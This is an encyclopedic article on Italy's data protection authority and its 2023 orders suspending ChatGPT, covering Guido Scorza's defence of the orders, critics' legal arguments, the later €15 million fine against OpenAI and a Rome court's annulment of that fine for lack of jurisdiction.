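# Guido Scorza and Italy's 2023 suspension of ChatGPT

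## Scorza, the Garante and the 2023 orders against ChatGPT

Guido Scorza is an Italian technology lawyer who sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), from 2020 until he resigned in January 2026. *Guido Scorza*, a biography that Italy's research network, GARR, published for a conference in June 2023, describes him as a founding partner of the law firm E-Lex, a journalist, and an adjunct professor teaching technology and privacy law at universities in Rome and Bologna. Before joining the Garante, he worked in private practice, ran national and European legal affairs for the Italian government's digital transformation team, and was legal adviser to the Minister for Innovation. He also worked on AI policy in a subgroup of the Council of Europe's committee on regulating AI.

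In March 2023 the Garante ordered OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by closing ChatGPT to Italian users for four weeks. Scorza became one of the order's best-known public defenders. In November 2024 the board fined OpenAI €15 million over the same conduct. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 because the Garante had lacked jurisdiction to impose it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

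### The Garante and the law it applies

The Garante is an independent public authority that enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, in Italy. It is governed by a board of four, who in 2023 were Pasquale Stanzione (president), Ginevra Cerrina Feroni (vice-president), Agostino Ghiglia and Scorza. The board takes its formal decisions in meetings, after one member has presented the case as rapporteur, and each published decision names the members who attended. Under an internal rule, the president may act in the board's place in an emergency if it cannot meet in time, but the board must ratify his measure at its next meeting, within thirty days. Otherwise the measure loses its effect from the moment he adopted it.

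The GDPR defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable person. It still applies when that information is online, so a company that trains an AI model on text from the web is processing the data of people who may never have used its product. OpenAI later told the Garante that over 99% of the data for the first stage of its training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large free archive of web pages. It added that it could not exclude personal information from training in advance, because the models needed it to learn how language works. Both statements appear in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which imposed the fine and contains the authority's fullest history of the case.

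A company must have a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR to process personal data. One such basis is consent, which people give beforehand. Another is contract, which lets the company use the data it needs to deliver a service people signed up for. A third is legitimate interest, which needs no consent, but the company's interest must outweigh the rights of the people concerned, and they can object afterwards, in effect opting out. The company must also be able to show that it has complied, a duty known as accountability. Under this duty, the company chooses its legal basis and the authority then checks the choice.

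Article 58 lets an authority act before it has finished investigating. The authority can temporarily limit processing or ban it, and it can order a company to make its processing comply with the law by a deadline. The Garante used the first power on 30 March 2023 and the second on 11 April.

The Garante could act alone because OpenAI did not yet fall under the one-stop-shop, the GDPR rule that gives cross-border cases to the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment. OpenAI told the Tribunale di Roma that it had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the first order. The Irish authority formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment only in February 2024.

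### The leak of 20 March 2023

The Garante opened its investigation after press reports of a 20 March fault in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traced the fault to redis-py, an open-source library that connected the company's servers to a store of temporary user data. The servers kept a shared pool of connections to that store. If a request was cancelled at the wrong moment, its answer could stay in the connection and go to the next person who used it. At 1 a.m. Pacific time, a change OpenAI made to its server caused a surge of cancelled requests, and some users began to receive other people's data.

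The fault let some users see the titles of another active user's chats, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. It may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active during a nine-hour window. These details included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of credit cards, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed that very few people's data had actually reached someone else. It emailed everyone who might be affected, including 440 people in Italy.

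OpenAI reported the leak to the Irish authority on 23 March but not to the Garante. It later explained that it was about to open its Irish subsidiary and had assumed the Irish authority would pass the information on. The Garante rejected that explanation because, in its view, Ireland had no special role at that date and OpenAI had to notify Italy as well.

### Order no. 112: the temporary limitation

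The first order, number 112, is dated 30 March 2023. Diffchecker's *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023* reproduces the whole text in two English machine translations, set side by side. The order is short, and only Stanzione signed it. He cited the emergency rule as his authority and found breaches of five GDPR articles. He listed the articles together without matching them to his findings, but their subjects make the connections fairly clear.

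Article 13 governs what a company must tell people when it collects data from them. Stanzione found that OpenAI gave no information to ChatGPT's users or to the other people whose data it had collected. This overstated the failure towards users, because OpenAI had a privacy policy, updated on 14 March. The Garante later examined that policy and found more specific faults: the policy was available only in English, people signing up did not see it before entering their details, and it did not explain that OpenAI used chats for training or used data about people who had never opened an account.

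Stanzione found no suitable legal basis under Article 6 for collecting personal data and using it to train the algorithms behind ChatGPT. This objection concerned how OpenAI had built the product, so no change to the website could resolve it.

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out its general principles, including that personal data must be accurate. Stanzione wrote that ChatGPT's answers did not always match the facts and that OpenAI was therefore processing people's data inaccurately. He gave no example of a false answer.

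Articles 8 and 25 concern children's consent to online services and the duty to build data protection into a product from the start. OpenAI's terms limited ChatGPT to people aged 13 or over, but the company did not check anyone's age. In Stanzione's view, the lack of checks exposed younger children to answers wholly unsuited to their development.

These grounds do not include the leak. Stanzione referred only to media coverage of how ChatGPT worked. The public announcement of 31 March, as reported in AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), mentioned the leak alongside the order, and many later accounts treat the leak as the order's cause. The leak did prompt the investigation, but the legal case for the temporary limitation rested on notice, legal basis, accuracy and age, and would have been the same without the leak.

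The order immediately barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. Stanzione applied it to people of all ages, partly because OpenAI had no way to tell children from adults. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done and offer any justification, and it risked fines and criminal penalties if it disobeyed.

The text of the order did not require OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline. The company chose to comply that way, according to *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (2023), a summary by the lawyers Laura Liguori and Eugenio Foco for the European Audiovisual Observatory. Access from Italy ended on the evening of 31 March, and OpenAI began refunding its paying customers there, according to VareseNews' *ChatGPT e privacy* (2023). It is hard to see how the company could have kept the service running for people whose data it was not allowed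 to process, so "ban" is a fair description of the effect. Read literally, though, the order also covered Italians whose data OpenAI had gathered for training, and blocking visitors from Italy did not remove that data from the models.

The board had not voted on any of this. Carlo Blengino (2023), a lawyer writing on a technology policy mailing list on 2 April, objected that the president had acted alone and had not explained why the matter was too urgent for the board to meet. In the order, Stanzione described the violations and stated that, on that basis, the conditions for the emergency rule were met. He did not say why a few more days would have mattered when ChatGPT had already been publicly available for four months.

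The board ratified the order on 8 April, well within the thirty-day limit. AGI's *ChatGPT, il Garante inizia l'esame delle proposte di OpenAi* (2023) names all four members, including Scorza, as meeting in extraordinary session that day. Scorza therefore belonged to the board that confirmed the order nine days after it was adopted, but he did not adopt it himself. By then, the order had led OpenAI to close ChatGPT in Italy, and the service had been offline for a week.

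### Order no. 114: the conditions for a return

OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 3 April offering to meet, and the Garante's board held a video conference with the company's top managers on 5 April. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI to address privacy concerns raised by Italian Data Protection Agency* (2023), OpenAI then promised to be more open about how it used data and checked ages, while the authority said it did not intend to slow AI development. OpenAI wrote again on 6 and 7 April, asking the Garante to lift the limitation altogether.

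The board did not go that far. On 11 April it adopted order no. 114, which appears in full in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). All four members attended, and Stanzione was rapporteur. They agreed to suspend the limitation once OpenAI had met seven conditions, due by 30 April, and they set two more with later dates. OpenAI had to:

1. publish a notice explaining to everyone whose data it had used for training, users or not, how and why it processed that data and what rights they had;
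2. give people in Italy, including non-users, a tool for objecting to the use of data about them that OpenAI had obtained from third parties;
3. give the same people a tool for correcting false personal information in ChatGPT's output or, where correction was technically impossible, for having their data erased;
4. place a link to the notice where new users would see it before registering, and show it to existing users when they first came back;
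5. stop relying on contract as the legal basis for training on users' data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead;
6. offer users an easy way to object to that training, if it chose legitimate interest;
7. ask all users in Italy for their age on their first visit after the service returned, and turn away those who declared themselves minors;
8. submit a plan by 31 May for real age verification, to start by 30 September at the latest, that would keep out children under 13 and any older minors whose parents had not agreed;
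9. run an information campaign by 15 May on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante, telling people that OpenAI had probably used their data for training and that they could have it erased.

In the fifth condition, the board told OpenAI to change the legal basis for its users' data only, and let the company choose between consent and legitimate interest. Stanzione's first order had found no legal basis for collecting training data in general, including text gathered from the web. For everyone other than users, the board now asked for a notice and for ways to object to the use of their data or have it corrected or erased, but it did not decide whether OpenAI had been entitled to collect that data. In *ChatGPT* (2023), the press release that accompanied the order, the Garante reserved the right to review OpenAI's choice of legal basis later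 and said that its investigation would continue.

Other European authorities were by now taking an interest. OpenAI had no lead authority, so each of them could have opened its own case and reached its own conclusions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where these authorities meet, discussed the matter on 13 April. According to the minutes, EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023), the Italian authority reported on what it had done, and the members discussed how to keep enforcement consistent. They set up a task force on ChatGPT to exchange information and cooperate on possible enforcement, but did not ask it to approve or review the Italian orders. They also agreed to prepare a mandate for one of their expert groups to work on generative AI more broadly.

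### The return of the service on 28 April

OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and reopened ChatGPT in Italy the same day. The Garante did not need to vote again, because under order no. 114 the limitation was suspended as soon as OpenAI complied. In a statement that day, reported in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT*, the Garante said that OpenAI had given users and non-users more information and accessible ways of exercising their rights.

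OpenAI had published a new privacy policy and a help page on how it trained its models, with links on the home, login and registration pages. It named legitimate interest as its legal basis for training and kept contract as the basis for running the service. Users could now fill in a form to keep their conversations out of training. A separate form let people object to the use of their data or ask for its deletion. Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023) noted that OpenAI opened this second form to users across the European Union, although the board had required it only for Italy.

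New users had to enter a date of birth, and OpenAI refused accounts to anyone who gave an age under 13. Those aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent had agreed. This was looser than the seventh condition, which required OpenAI to exclude everyone who declared an age under 18. A child could also get past the age check by entering an earlier birth year.

The board had asked OpenAI to let people have inaccurate information about themselves corrected or erased. OpenAI offered only erasure and said correction was "technically impossible" for the time being, The Next Web reported. The third condition allowed for this, so OpenAI had met its terms, but it had largely left unanswered Stanzione's finding that ChatGPT produced inaccurate personal data. In November 2023 OpenAI told the Garante more fully that it corrected errors where it could, for instance by further training, and where that failed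 it kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers.

Age verification and the information campaign were still outstanding when the service returned. On 31 May OpenAI sent the authority a range of options for checking age, from credit cards to Italy's public digital identity system, and pointed out that Europe had no agreed position. The Garante replied in June that the choice was the company's. At the end of September OpenAI picked Yoti, an outside firm that would estimate a user's age from a selfie or read it from an identity document. By November, after a short trial, OpenAI had added a credit card check. Yoti would pass on only the result and a session number, so OpenAI would not see the photograph or the document.

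OpenAI and the Garante never reached agreement on the campaign. On 15 May, the day of the deadline, OpenAI reported that its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had given an interview to *La Repubblica* and that it had bought space in that newspaper and in *La Stampa*. It also had a page for users on its website and proposed making a video with the authority. Three days later the Garante objected strongly because OpenAI had agreed none of the content with it beforehand. The company then offered to arrange messages on national television and radio. In June the authority said the newspaper and television plans were below expectations and unlikely to reach the intended public, and it refused to let OpenAI use its logo. In November 2024 the board counted the missing campaign among the violations for which it fined the company.

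## How Scorza defended the suspension, and what critics answered

Scorza spoke to the press in the first days of the suspension. The law firm Clifford Chance paraphrased his arguments in *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing operations*, dated 6 April 2023, but did not name the outlet. He must have spoken before the video conference of 5 April, because he said it was still to come.

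### Scorza's three reasons

Scorza gave three reasons why ChatGPT did not comply with the GDPR. OpenAI had collected the data of billions of people to train its algorithm without telling them beforehand and, on the evidence the Garante had, without a proper legal basis. It had not told ChatGPT's users why or how it processed their data. And ChatGPT's answers could contain inaccurate personal data.

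These reasons closely match the written order, with a few differences. The order doesn't say how many people were affected, so "billions" is Scorza's own rough figure. He was more careful than Stanzione about the legal basis, tying that finding to the evidence available so far. He was also more accurate about users, because he didn't repeat Stanzione's claim that they received no information at all.

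The largest difference is that Scorza's list leaves out the missing age check. According to Clifford Chance, the Garante said the missing check played a pivotal role in its decision to act. The firm may have shortened Scorza's remarks. If not, he was defending the order mainly as a case about training data, which OpenAI could not answer by changing its website. The other faults were easier to fix. Enrico Nardelli, a computer scientist writing on the mailing list where Blengino criticised the order, expected OpenAI to fix the notice and the age check in less than six months.

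### The joint remedy

Scorza envisaged the Garante and OpenAI examining the problems together and agreeing on how to fix them, starting with the video conference. OpenAI could instead have challenged the order in court within 60 days. IRIS, the European Audiovisual Observatory's legal newsletter, reported that OpenAI formally told the Garante it was ready to cooperate at once and look for a shared solution. Within a week of the video conference, the Garante's board, with Scorza present, had turned OpenAI's proposals into the conditions for ChatGPT's return.

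Clifford Chance described the Garante's method as stopping the processing first and investigating later. The firm acknowledged that this might look restrictive, but thought it had arguably proved effective at starting a dialogue and preferable to simply imposing a penalty. But OpenAI was hardly negotiating as an equal while its service was offline in Italy, and cooperating did not protect it from a penalty. In *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante*, an article for the newspaper *Il Foglio*, Lucio Scudiero (2023) predicted on 1 April that OpenAI would probably be fined whatever remedies it offered, and the board did fine it the following year. The talks settled when ChatGPT could return to Italy but left open whether OpenAI had broken the law.

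Scorza acknowledged at a conference in 2024 that the suspension had been unpopular with Italian consumers, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Scorza*. His own defence of it in the spring of 2023 consisted of his three reasons and the joint plan. Lawyers and academics outside the authority supplied most of the detailed replies to its critics.

### Whether the Garante "blocked" ChatGPT

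The jurist Vitalba Azzollini rejected the common description of the order as a block in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, a newspaper article of 5 April 2023. Azzollini wrote that the Garante had limited the processing of certain data and that OpenAI could have kept ChatGPT running in Italy without processing that data. OpenAI closed the service instead, apparently because it could not separate the data of people in Italy from the rest.

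Azzollini then argued that OpenAI's reason for closing the service was itself evidence of a violation. The GDPR entitles each person to have data about them corrected, erased or restricted. If OpenAI could not isolate the data of people in Italy when a regulator demanded it, she reasoned, it presumably could not isolate one person's data when that person asked.

The argument is strong for training data, because a newspaper archive does not label which people in it live in Italy, and a trained model does not keep a separate file on each of them. It is weaker for users, because OpenAI could hardly have served people in Italy without processing their data.

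Azzollini also defined "limitation" too narrowly. She took her definition from a passage in the GDPR's preamble about how a company can set selected data aside, for instance by making it unavailable to users. But the Garante acted under Article 58, which lets an authority impose a limitation "including a ban on processing". The Italian text of the GDPR uses the same word, *limitazione*, in both places.

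The Garante itself used the word "block". It announced that it "blocks ChatGPT" in the headline of its press release of 31 March, which appears in English as *Artificial intelligence*. The Garante (2024) again referred to an initial block in a summary of its work in 2023. Yet Clifford Chance reported that the authority had also explained that its order did not prevent ChatGPT from operating in Italy altogether.

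Other writers disagreed about who was responsible for the closure. Michele Mezza (2023), in *La solitudine del Garante*, argued that only a self-serving reading could turn the order into a diktat, because the authority had no coercive powers and had merely given OpenAI twenty days to state its intentions. This is wrong, since the limitation took effect immediately and OpenAI risked penalties for ignoring it. Aloisi and De Stefano (2023), in *Generative AI needs more than a light touch*, argued that OpenAI had chosen to withdraw and let the regulator take the blame. In AP's December 2024 report *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, however, a company spokesperson said that the Garante had "ordered us to stop offering ChatGPT". The order did not contain that instruction. Critics could still fairly say that the Garante had in effect blocked ChatGPT, but not that it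 had ruled against the product itself.

### Proportionality and innovation

In *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, published the day the order became public, technology lawyer Etienne Wery (2023) wrote that the Italian authority had brought out a bazooka. He thought it had acted hastily, given thin reasons and missed the fundamental questions that AI raises under the GDPR. The industry experts in ITPro's *Italy's ChatGPT ban branded an "overreaction" by experts* called the order a hindrance to innovation and a distraction from legitimate concerns about AI and privacy. Luca Megale, whose article in an Italian administrative law journal is the subject of LUMSA's *The Italian Privacy Guarantor vs. ChatGPT*, criticized the law behind the order. He considered the GDPR outdated and asked how well its enforcement protected users.

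The order's defenders rejected the charge that the Garante was obstructing progress. Ruben Razzante (2023), in *Intelligenza artificiale, dal Garante un altolà opportuno*, welcomed the order as timely and argued that innovation must go together with fundamental rights. Azzollini recalled March 2020, when the Garante objected to some pandemic contact-tracing plans and many Italians dismissed its objections as fussing. She wrote that people had seen privacy as an obstacle to public health then and saw it as an obstacle to science now.

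Azzollini argued that an administrative authority cannot choose whether to apply the law, in reply to those who wanted the Garante to hold back because the GDPR is poorly suited to AI. He said the authority must protect people's rights first and can begin a dialogue afterwards. Scorza's joint plan followed the same order.

This reply shows that the Garante had to act, but not that it had to suspend ChatGPT. Article 58 offers a range of measures, from a warning to a ban. Under the GDPR's preamble, the measure chosen should be appropriate, necessary and proportionate, and a company should have the chance to be heard before an authority takes a measure that harms it. The Garante heard OpenAI only after the suspension. It could have started with the conditions that its board adopted on 11 April and left the service running in the meantime.

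OpenAI met the first seven conditions in 17 days, and the Italian market was closed to it until it did. Nobody can know how long it would have taken without that pressure, and Clifford Chance's favourable view of the method rests largely on the results.

Some lawyers thought the violations were serious enough to justify urgency. Maurizio Borghi, a professor at the University of Turin, added to Blengino's analysis that the main problem was the combination of OpenAI processing millions of people's data without a legal basis and ChatGPT systematically producing false information about them. He argued that together these amounted to a grave violation that could support an emergency measure. This is a better justification than the one Stanzione gave, but Stanzione did not make it, and the critics were right that the order did not explain its urgency.

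The critics' claim about innovation has less support. Italians lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks, which hurt people who used it for work or study, but the board had not asked OpenAI to withdraw or rebuild a model.

### One country acting alone

Scudiero pointed out on the first full day of the suspension that the authorities of all 27 member states were free to follow Italy without coordinating. He hoped they would not, because a cross-border problem called for a common answer. Oreste Pollicino and De Gregorio, in *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, also put the lack of European coordination among the main questions the case raised.

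A contributor to Univr Magazine, the University of Verona's magazine, took the opposite view. The writer asked whether other member states should not also be troubled if OpenAI had broken a European regulation in several ways. The writer, who lived in France, praised Italy for being ahead of its neighbours in letting an independent authority suspend activities that broke European law. But the GDPR gives every national authority this power, and the others did not use it.

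By 6 April, according to Clifford Chance, the French, German and Irish data protection authorities had contacted the Garante to learn the basis for its order, and the French authority had received two complaints. The Spanish authority had received no complaints but did not rule out an investigation. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, wanted both EU and national authorities to investigate. Outside Europe, Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation on 4 April after a complaint. Dessislava Savova, a partner at Clifford Chance, had told *Politico* that the order was a "wake-up call" that would lead other regulators to take a position sooner.

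In a survey of new Italian and European rules on digital technology, Orlando (2023) described the EDPB's task force on ChatGPT as a consequence of the Italian order. The coordination, which came two weeks after the order, was therefore partly a response to it.

The worst outcome critics feared did not happen, as no other EU authority ordered a similar suspension that spring. Their milder objection still holds, because for four weeks people in Italy could not use a service that was available in France and Austria under the same regulation. The Garante could legally act alone because the one-stop-shop did not yet cover OpenAI, but it could have consulted its counterparts first, and the order mentions no such consultation. How long Italy could keep acting alone once OpenAI had an Irish establishment became a separate dispute, and the later fine failed on that point.

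### Age checks and the data they need

Scudiero also pointed out a paradox in the demand for age checks, which is that a company has to learn something about every prospective user to keep children out. He cited the Garante's own experience with the video app TikTok, which it had subjected to a similar measure in early 2021. The authority lifted that measure after TikTok promised stronger checks, and announced that the company would consider using AI to identify users under 13. According to Scudiero, the company would monitor how its users behave, use that data to build a model of how children behave, and then test each user against the model. It would collect a good deal of personal data, much of it about adults, and would sometimes get a person's age wrong.

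Scorza's three reasons do not address this point, and in practice the Garante left the choice of method to OpenAI. The best reply is the GDPR's data minimisation rule, which allows a company to collect only the data it needs for its purpose. A service with an age limit needs to know whether a person is old enough, which is much less information than a date of birth or a copy of a passport. OpenAI's later arrangement with Yoti followed this principle.

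This reduces the problem without removing it, because someone still has to examine the face or the document. The date-of-birth question that OpenAI used in April 2023 collects far less data but is easy to evade. A reliable check requires some extra data collection, so Scudiero's objection identifies a real drawback. Whether that drawback is too great depends on how much harm ChatGPT's answers could do to a child, and Stanzione gave no evidence about that harm in his order.

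Scudiero also wrote that OpenAI's minimum age of 13 should have been at least 14 under Italian rules. He did not think this mattered much, since nobody had yet found a satisfactory way to check either age online.

### False statements about real people

Scorza's third reason, inaccurate output, puzzled some of the computer scientists on the mailing list. Guido Vetere, in the same discussion as Blengino, asked whether a false statement about someone can violate their privacy when its source carries a warning that its statements are sometimes false, and suggested satire sites as a comparison. Stefano Zacchiroli wrote that if he published a website full of nonsense about living people, he would at most risk a defamation complaint, and he could not see why a data protection authority should be able to close the site. Borghi (2023) replied that the matter becomes the Garante's business if producing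 the nonsense requires processing the data of millions of unsuspecting people.

Borghi's reply shifts the focus from the false statement to the training behind it. A more direct answer is the GDPR's accuracy principle in Article 5, which obliges companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about Ortensia Valdarchi, an invented pharmacist in Parma, and it generates a false statement that a court convicted her of fraud in 2019. The statement is personal data because her name, profession and town identify her. False statements count as personal data too, since the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected would otherwise be meaningless. The company processed the data by producing the statement with its own model. On a plain reading, the company has breached the accuracy principle, and Valdarchi can ask it to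 fix the error.

The company's one serious defence would be that its purpose is to generate plausible text, with a warning attached, since under the GDPR accuracy is judged in light of the purpose for which data is processed. This is Vetere's comparison with satire in legal form, and it would probably succeed if the user had asked for a comic story. But this user wanted to know who Valdarchi was. A reader of a satire site knows that the whole page is a joke, whereas the chatbot's answer may mix her real job with an imaginary conviction without indicating which is real. Vetere himself thought ChatGPT should state clearly that its answers are inventions that sometimes happen to be plausible.

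Azzollini addressed a similar objection, that search engines also return false information. She replied that people using a search engine can look at the sources and decide which to trust, while ChatGPT supplies a finished product whose sources were lost in training. A search engine can also remove a particular result when the person it concerns asks.

Defamation law would not always help Valdarchi either. In Italian criminal law, defamation requires someone to communicate the insult to more than one person, and here a machine gave one answer to one user. The GDPR would apply even if she had typed the question herself and nobody else ever saw the reply. In *ChatGPT, dati e identità personale* (2023), Salvatore Sapienza approached such cases through the right to personal identity, which in Italian law protects people from being misrepresented even if their reputation does not suffer.

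A false statement is harder to correct in a model than in a newspaper article, because the model contains no entry about Valdarchi's conviction for an engineer to delete. Clifford Chance noted how difficult it is to keep a corrected error from reappearing in later answers. The company could block all answers about her, but that would also remove true information, and possibly information about anyone else with the same name.

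Zacchiroli's objection therefore fails as a general claim, because a false statement about a person can breach data protection law. It is stronger as an objection to the scale of the Garante's response. Valdarchi's case would justify an order to correct or suppress one answer, which is a much narrower measure than stopping the processing of everyone's data in Italy. Borghi and Azzollini tried to justify the broader measure by arguing that false output harms people and so rules out legitimate interest as a basis for processing their data. Azzollini stated the test too strictly, as if the company's interest had to coincide with or resemble that of the people concerned, when the GDPR requires the two to be weighed against each other. The board, which included Scorza, did not go as far as either of them. On 11 April it allowed OpenAI to choose legitimate interest as its basis for training on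 users' data, although ChatGPT was still producing false information about people.

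## The €15 million fine and the judgment that annulled it

The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned to Italy. It sent OpenAI further questions in October 2023 and opened penalty proceedings on 26 January 2024. OpenAI answered in writing in March and at a hearing in Rome in April. On 2 November 2024 the board adopted decision no. 755, which fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The Garante announced both penalties and the end of its investigation in a press release on 20 December (Garante privacy, 2024).

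All four board members, including Scorza, attended the meeting. Cerrina Feroni was the rapporteur, and she signed the decision with Stanzione and the authority's secretary general. The text gives the board's shared reasoning and does not record how anyone voted, so it does not show what Scorza thought of the fine.

### What the board found

OpenAI argued that the GDPR did not yet apply to it when it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It said that it had released a free research preview without expecting a mass consumer service, and that its duties began only once people in the EU had discovered ChatGPT and started using it as a service. The board replied that the GDPR applies when a company offers a service to people in the EU, which depends on the company's conduct, not on who finds the service. It inferred OpenAI's intention from the fact that ChatGPT was online, free and easy to use,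 and that the company's lawyers began work on GDPR documents six weeks after the launch. This reasoning is rather weak, because a website does not count as an offer to people in the EU merely because they can reach it. OpenAI had also pointed out that the interface was only in English and that Italy was not a target market.

The board found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis for training ChatGPT before it started. This finding was narrower than the news coverage suggested, such as the AP report that quoted the Garante as saying OpenAI had trained ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis".

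OpenAI had produced two documents. One was an impact assessment, which sets out the risks of a company's data processing and how the company will reduce them. Its first draft was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after the launch. The other was an undated assessment of OpenAI's legitimate interest, and OpenAI later said it had finished the first draft on the same day. OpenAI also cited its privacy policy of 14 March 2023, which mentioned a legitimate interest in developing its services, but the board considered this too late and too vague. At the hearing, OpenAI added that its policy at launch had already named legitimate interest as the basis for improving the service. The Garante recorded that claim in its decision but did not answer it directly.

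The violation was therefore one of accountability. A company with an assessment dated before the launch, even a badly reasoned one, might have avoided this finding. The board did not decide whether legitimate interest can justify training a model on people's data, which it treated as a continuing question and sent to the Irish authority.

The board's case on privacy information was stronger. OpenAI argued that it had published more than 170 posts, research papers and articles since 2016, some of which explained how it trained models on public internet data. The board answered that ordinary people had no reason to look for them, especially if they had never used ChatGPT. It also found the policy's references to "improving" the services inadequate, because almost every online company uses that phrase and few readers would take it to mean training a language model on their chats.

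The board's reasoning on age checks relied on contract law. OpenAI's terms required users aged 13 to 17 to have a parent's permission, and the company gave its contract with users as the legal basis for running the service. Without any check, it could not show that a parent had agreed or that a teenager's contract was valid. OpenAI objected that neither Italian law nor the GDPR requires age verification. The board replied that the lack of a common standard did not excuse the company from making a reasonable effort. The board dropped a separate charge under Article 8, on children's consent, because OpenAI relied on contract, not consent.

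The board also found OpenAI in breach for not reporting the March 2023 leak to the Garante and for not running the information campaign as ordered.

The board, on which Scorza sat, never ruled on the accuracy charge, although inaccurate output had been one of his three reasons for defending the suspension. The board considered that ChatGPT was still producing false information about people when OpenAI's Irish establishment gained recognition in February 2024, so it sent this charge to Ireland as well.

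### How the fine reached €15 million

The board gave each violation a date on which it was complete. These dates later became central to the court case.

| Violation | GDPR articles | Date complete | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proof of a legal basis before launch | 5(2), 6 | 30 November 2022 | Part of a joint €9 million |
| Inadequate privacy information | 5(1)(a), 12, 13 | 30 November 2022 | Part of a joint €9 million |
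| No age checks | 24, 25(1) | 30 November 2022 | Part of a joint €9 million |
| Failure to report the leak to the Garante | 33 | 23 March 2023 | €320,000 |
| Failure to run the campaign as ordered | 83(5)(e) | 15 May 2023 | €5.68 million |

The board set one amount for the violations involving legal basis, privacy information and age checks because it regarded them as parts of the same conduct. In such cases the GDPR caps the total at the maximum for the most serious violation, which here was the failure to inform people. That maximum is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. OpenAI's turnover in 2023 was about $1.03 billion, or €948 million, so the cap was about €38 million. The full €15 million fine was 1.58% of that turnover.

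The board rated this group of violations as highly serious. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and OpenAI might have collected data about anyone in the country who appeared on the web. The board found gross negligence because the company had launched a worldwide service without minimum safeguards. It gave OpenAI no credit for the violations lasting only four months, because the Garante's intervention had ended them. It did give credit for the new privacy notices, the age gate and OpenAI's steps to limit personal data in training. According to AFP's *Italy fines OpenAI 15 million euros after ChatGPT probe* (2024), the Garante said the amount also reflected the company's cooperative attitude.

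The missing campaign accounted for 38% of the fine, almost eighteen times as much as the unreported leak. The GDPR puts disobeying an authority's order in its most serious category, and the board did not accept the short deadline or OpenAI's small staff as excuses. The board treated the leak as minor because it might have affected only a few hundred people in Italy and OpenAI fixed it quickly.

The final part of the decision appears to contain a drafting error. The list of violations it fines includes Article 32, on security, which the board had not found OpenAI to have breached. The list omits Article 33, on reporting leaks, and the failure to run the campaign.

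The board ordered the new campaign under a power in the Italian data protection code that it had never used before, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). OpenAI had to submit a plan within 60 days and begin the campaign within 45 days of the Garante's approval. For six months, it would have to explain on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and on the internet how ChatGPT worked, how OpenAI collected training data, and how people could object or have their data erased.

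OpenAI could have settled the case by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it announced an appeal instead. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI fined €15 million* (2024) reported that the company called the decision "disproportionate" and put the fine at nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the year. The GDPR sets maximum fines by worldwide turnover, not national revenue, though a court can consider Italian revenue when judging proportionality. The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary also questioned the amount, since Clearview AI, a company with a reputation for mass biometric surveillance, had received a fine of only €20 million. It found the violations themselves hard to dispute, though.

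Some Italian technologists criticised the Garante's decision for a different reason. In a mailing-list thread, one contributor asked why the authority had pursued only OpenAI, when Meta, Google and Anthropic had presumably used Common Crawl too. The contributor also expected the campaign to give OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, six months of officially approved publicity.

### The appeal and the dates that decided it

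OpenAI challenged the decision before the Tribunale di Roma on ten grounds. On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full amount, which it did in May. Filing the appeal had already suspended the campaign order automatically. A single judge, Damiana Colla, heard the case on 18 March 2026 and annulled the decision the same day.

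She accepted OpenAI's first ground, that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction when it imposed the fine. The main dates were:

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI launches ChatGPT without an establishment in the EU.
- **24 March 2023:** OpenAI incorporates its Irish subsidiary.
- **26 January 2024:** The Garante opens penalty proceedings.
- **15 February 2024:** The Irish authority recognises the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment.
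- **2 November 2024:** The Garante's board adopts the fine.

Article 55 of the GDPR lets each authority act in its own country, unless the one-stop-shop in Article 56 gives the case to a lead authority. The GDPR does not specify what happens if a company acquires a main EU establishment while a case is under way.

To fill that gap, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) turned to Opinion 8/2019, which the EDPB had adopted in July 2019 at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. The opinion is guidance, not legislation, but the judge treated it as authoritative because it helps authorities apply the GDPR consistently. Under the opinion, if a company from outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) sets up its main establishment there during a case, the authority handling the case must transfer it to the new lead authority, which continues it in cooperation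 with the others. A change of establishment makes no difference once an authority has reached a final decision.

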